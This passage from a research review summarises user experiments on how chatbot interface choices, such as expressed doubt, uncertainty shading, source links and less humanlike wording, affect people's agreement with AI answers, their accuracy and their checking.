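| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Minutes per question | Wish to use the AI (out of 5) |
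|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 | |

Compared with answers that expressed no doubt, the first-person wording significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. It also made people less keen to use the AI. The impersonal wording had smaller, non-significant effects on agreement and accuracy. But the two wordings did not differ significantly on those two measures, so the experiment doesn't show that saying "I" makes an expression of doubt more useful.

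The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers added the doubt at random. "I'm not sure" was as likely to precede a right answer as a wrong one, so it didn't indicate which answers to reject. It seems to have helped by making people check other sources. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet themselves for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of those that didn't. A user who reads "I'm not sure" about a medicine and then checks the leaflet benefits even if the chatbot was right.

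The AI's poor accuracy also made doubt more helpful than it would usually be. An exploratory analysis by Kim, Liao and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Within the first-person group, an expression of doubt lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%). If a chatbot is right on a share *q* of questions and expresses doubt at random, the overall change in points is

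8.4 · (1 − *q*) − 3.0 · *q*.

This is positive only when *q* is below about 74%, so random doubt would make people slightly less accurate with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. The estimate is uncertain because these differences are small and a comparison of whole groups found no loss of accuracy when the AI was right. But it suggests that doubt is useful with an accurate chatbot only if it appears mostly on wrong answers.

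Seeing the AI express doubt about some answers may also have made people warier of the rest. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group answered correctly an estimated 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt. The two figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure", did not make the AI seem more humanlike. The average rating was 3.00 out of 5 with first-person doubt and 3.07 without any expressed doubt. However, the wording may have changed how people explained the uncertainty. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often mentioned hard questions or conflicting information. A few people suspected that the AI was trying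 to seem human or avoid liability.

### Showing where the doubt lies

A chatbot's answer about a medicine may be reliable on what the medicine treats but doubtful on how long to wait after drinking alcohol before taking it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing users such differences helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web.

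One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. A fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability.

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. The bar and the diagram didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to check other sources less. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy, although Villavicencio and colleagues note that the questions may have been too hard.

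Agreement may have increased because the words without shading looked as if they had been verified. But a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may give a word a low probability because several others would have fitted equally well, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false sentence. The diagram may have reduced checking because it already listed objections, so people felt that someone had done the checking for them. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

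The displays differed in visual design and in the source of their uncertainty estimates, as well as in level of detail. The shading came from word probabilities, while the bar and the diagram relied on the model's own statements about how uncertain it was. Villavicencio and colleagues chose the designs and sources to match current practice, but these differences make it hard to tell whether the level of detail caused the results.

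Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested highlighting in a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people representative of US adults. The participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Some saw orange highlighting on text the AI was supposedly unsure about, and others also saw green highlighting on text it was supposedly confident about.

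Highlighting lowered people's trust and their willingness to share the answer, whether the highlighting indicated high or low confidence. Perhaps any mark reminded people that the AI could be wrong. The experiment measured stated trust, so it doesn't conflict with Villavicencio and colleagues' finding that shading increased agreement. It shows that designers can't assume users will find a signal of confidence reassuring.

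### Links, highlighted contradictions and prompts to check

In Li and Aral's experiment, links to sources made people trust answers more, and broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Showing what percentage of other users had found an answer helpful also changed trust, although the researchers had picked the percentages at random.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that real, relevant sources made people agree less with wrong answers, but most participants never clicked a link. A link helps someone who opens it and notices that the page doesn't support the answer, but it may only make the answer look better supported to everyone else.

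An interface can also show the steps behind a claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) illustrates two kinds of error that users of data-analysis chatbots would need to find. In the first, the program correctly calculates that the United States had 1,844 times as many sessions as Colombia, but the chatbot writes "over 2,000 times". A user who can see the calculated number can spot the mismatch. In the second, the chatbot is supposed to analyse people aged 45 to 70 but includes every age group. The claim matches the calculation, so the user has to notice that the step selecting those ages is missing.

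Lee and colleagues suggest highlighting the differences between two answers so that users don't have to find them, but they did not test this. The coloured sentences in Swoopes and colleagues' study come closest, but they marked similarities rather than differences and had no significant effect.

A developer could also have the model answer each question twice in the background and prompt the user to check only when the two answers conflict. If the chatbot behaved like the one in the earlier example, which was asked the same question twice, most of these prompts would appear on wrong answers, so they would warn users far better than a notice on every answer. But most wrong answers would have no prompt, and users might assume those were safe to rely on.

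An interface can advise users to check an answer without showing them conflicting ones. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, a general disclaimer encouraging people to verify the advice helped with logic questions but not with estimates. Kim, Liao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which "cognitive forcing functions", features designed to make people think before accepting advice, reduced overreliance on AI. That study predates ChatGPT. Using such features takes effort, which may be one reason chatbots seldom include them.

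### Making answers sound less human

Another approach is to remove wording that makes a chatbot sound like a person. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 ways to do this, drawn from 20 earlier papers and from 350 people in the United States who edited 700 real or typical chatbot answers to make them less humanlike. Only five of the 11 papers that proposed changes to a system's output tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism.

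Participants almost always removed "I" when they thought it suggested a sense of self. They also removed apologies, compliments, opinions and questions such as "How does this make you feel?" They often deleted expressions of uncertainty because doubt seemed to require a mind, and one participant even objected to "Confidence: 100%". But on subjective matters, they added uncertainty so that the chatbot would not seem to hold a view.

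Such edits can remove information that users need. Some participants cut qualifications and details that the question hadn't asked for, because explaining too much suggested a thought process. In an answer about a medicine, this could remove the warning that the advice changes at higher doses. Removing "I'm not sure" would also remove the wording that made participants in Kim, Liao and colleagues' study more accurate.

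Other edits did not fix the problem. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 so that it said it had been a "young AI" in those years. The new wording discloses that the speaker is an AI but still implies that it had a childhood.

Developers can make similar changes automatically. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) presents a system prompt with seven rules for AI programming tools. The rules forbid the first person, emotional words, hedges such as "it seems", expressions of preference, references to earlier parts of the conversation, chatty phrasing and pleasantries. For example, "Unfortunately, the test fails" becomes "The test fails".

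Miller tested the prompt on Claude Sonnet 4 in 780 short conversations about programming, half with the rules and half without. With the rules, forbidden expressions fell from 1,233 to 33. The answers were also 49% shorter, but that explains only part of the drop, since the rate of forbidden expressions fell from roughly 6 to 0.3 per 1,000 words.

This is good evidence that a system prompt can change how a chatbot writes. It provides little evidence about users, because nobody read the answers to look for mistakes. Miller also did not check whether the shorter answers were as correct or complete, so the half that was cut may have included useful explanations and warnings as well as chatter.

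Miller argues that "I've fixed the bug" implies that the tool has verified its work, whereas "Applied patch to line 42" invites the programmer to verify it. That is plausible, but the second message also includes the location of the change. A fair test would compare "Applied patch to line 42" with "I've applied a patch to line 42". If programmers checked the work equally often after either message, the useful change would be the added detail, not the removal of "I".

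The rule on hedging also needs testing with users. It replaces phrases such as "not sure if" with words such as "unverified", which describe the evidence rather than the speaker. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment, impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") did not significantly improve participants' accuracy. "Unverified" might work better because users can see from it that the answer still needs checking.

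Together, the experiments by Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's style affects how people see it more than it affects how well they judge its answers.

### Results by outcome

None of these experiments tested whether people can spot an evasion, and most of the changes seem unlikely to help them do so. If a pharmacy's system prompt forbids mentioning doses, a second answer will probably omit them too. Shading marks doubtful words, so it can't show that a sentence is missing. A link to the medicine's full leaflet would be more useful, because the user could look up the dose there.

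The last column of the table therefore covers only errors. An empty cell means none of the studies named in this section measured that outcome.

| Change | Attributed mind | Reliance | Detection of error or evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three answers | Conflict lowered the AI's perceived capacity (Lee and colleagues) | Conflict among three answers made people switch less, whether the majority was right or wrong (Lee and colleagues) | Conflict improved adjusted scores with two answers, but not significantly with three (Lee and colleagues) |
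| Ten answers | No significant effect on anthropomorphism (Swoopes and colleagues) | No significant effect on stated trust (Swoopes and colleagues) | |
| "I'm not sure, but" | No effect on humanlikeness (Kim, Liao and colleagues) | Less agreement (Kim, Liao and colleagues) | Higher accuracy, with an AI that was wrong half the time (Kim, Liao and colleagues) |
| "It's not clear, but" | No effect on humanlikeness (Kim, Liao and colleagues) | No significant effect (Kim, Liao and colleagues) | No significant effect (Kim, Liao and colleagues) |
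| Uncertainty bar or diagram | | No increase in agreement; less outside checking with the diagram (Villavicencio and colleagues) | No reliable gain in accuracy (Villavicencio and colleagues) |
| Shaded or highlighted text | | More agreement (Villavicencio and colleagues), but less stated trust (Li and Aral) | No reliable gain in accuracy (Villavicencio and colleagues) |
| Source links | | More stated trust, even with invalid links (Li and Aral) | Less agreement with wrong answers when sources were real (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) |
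| Less humanlike style | Seemed less like a person (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues) | No difference in a trust game (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) | No reliable difference on wrong answers (Yazan and colleagues) |
| Highlighted contradictions | | | |
| Advice to check | | More appropriate on logic questions, but not on estimates (Bo and colleagues) | |
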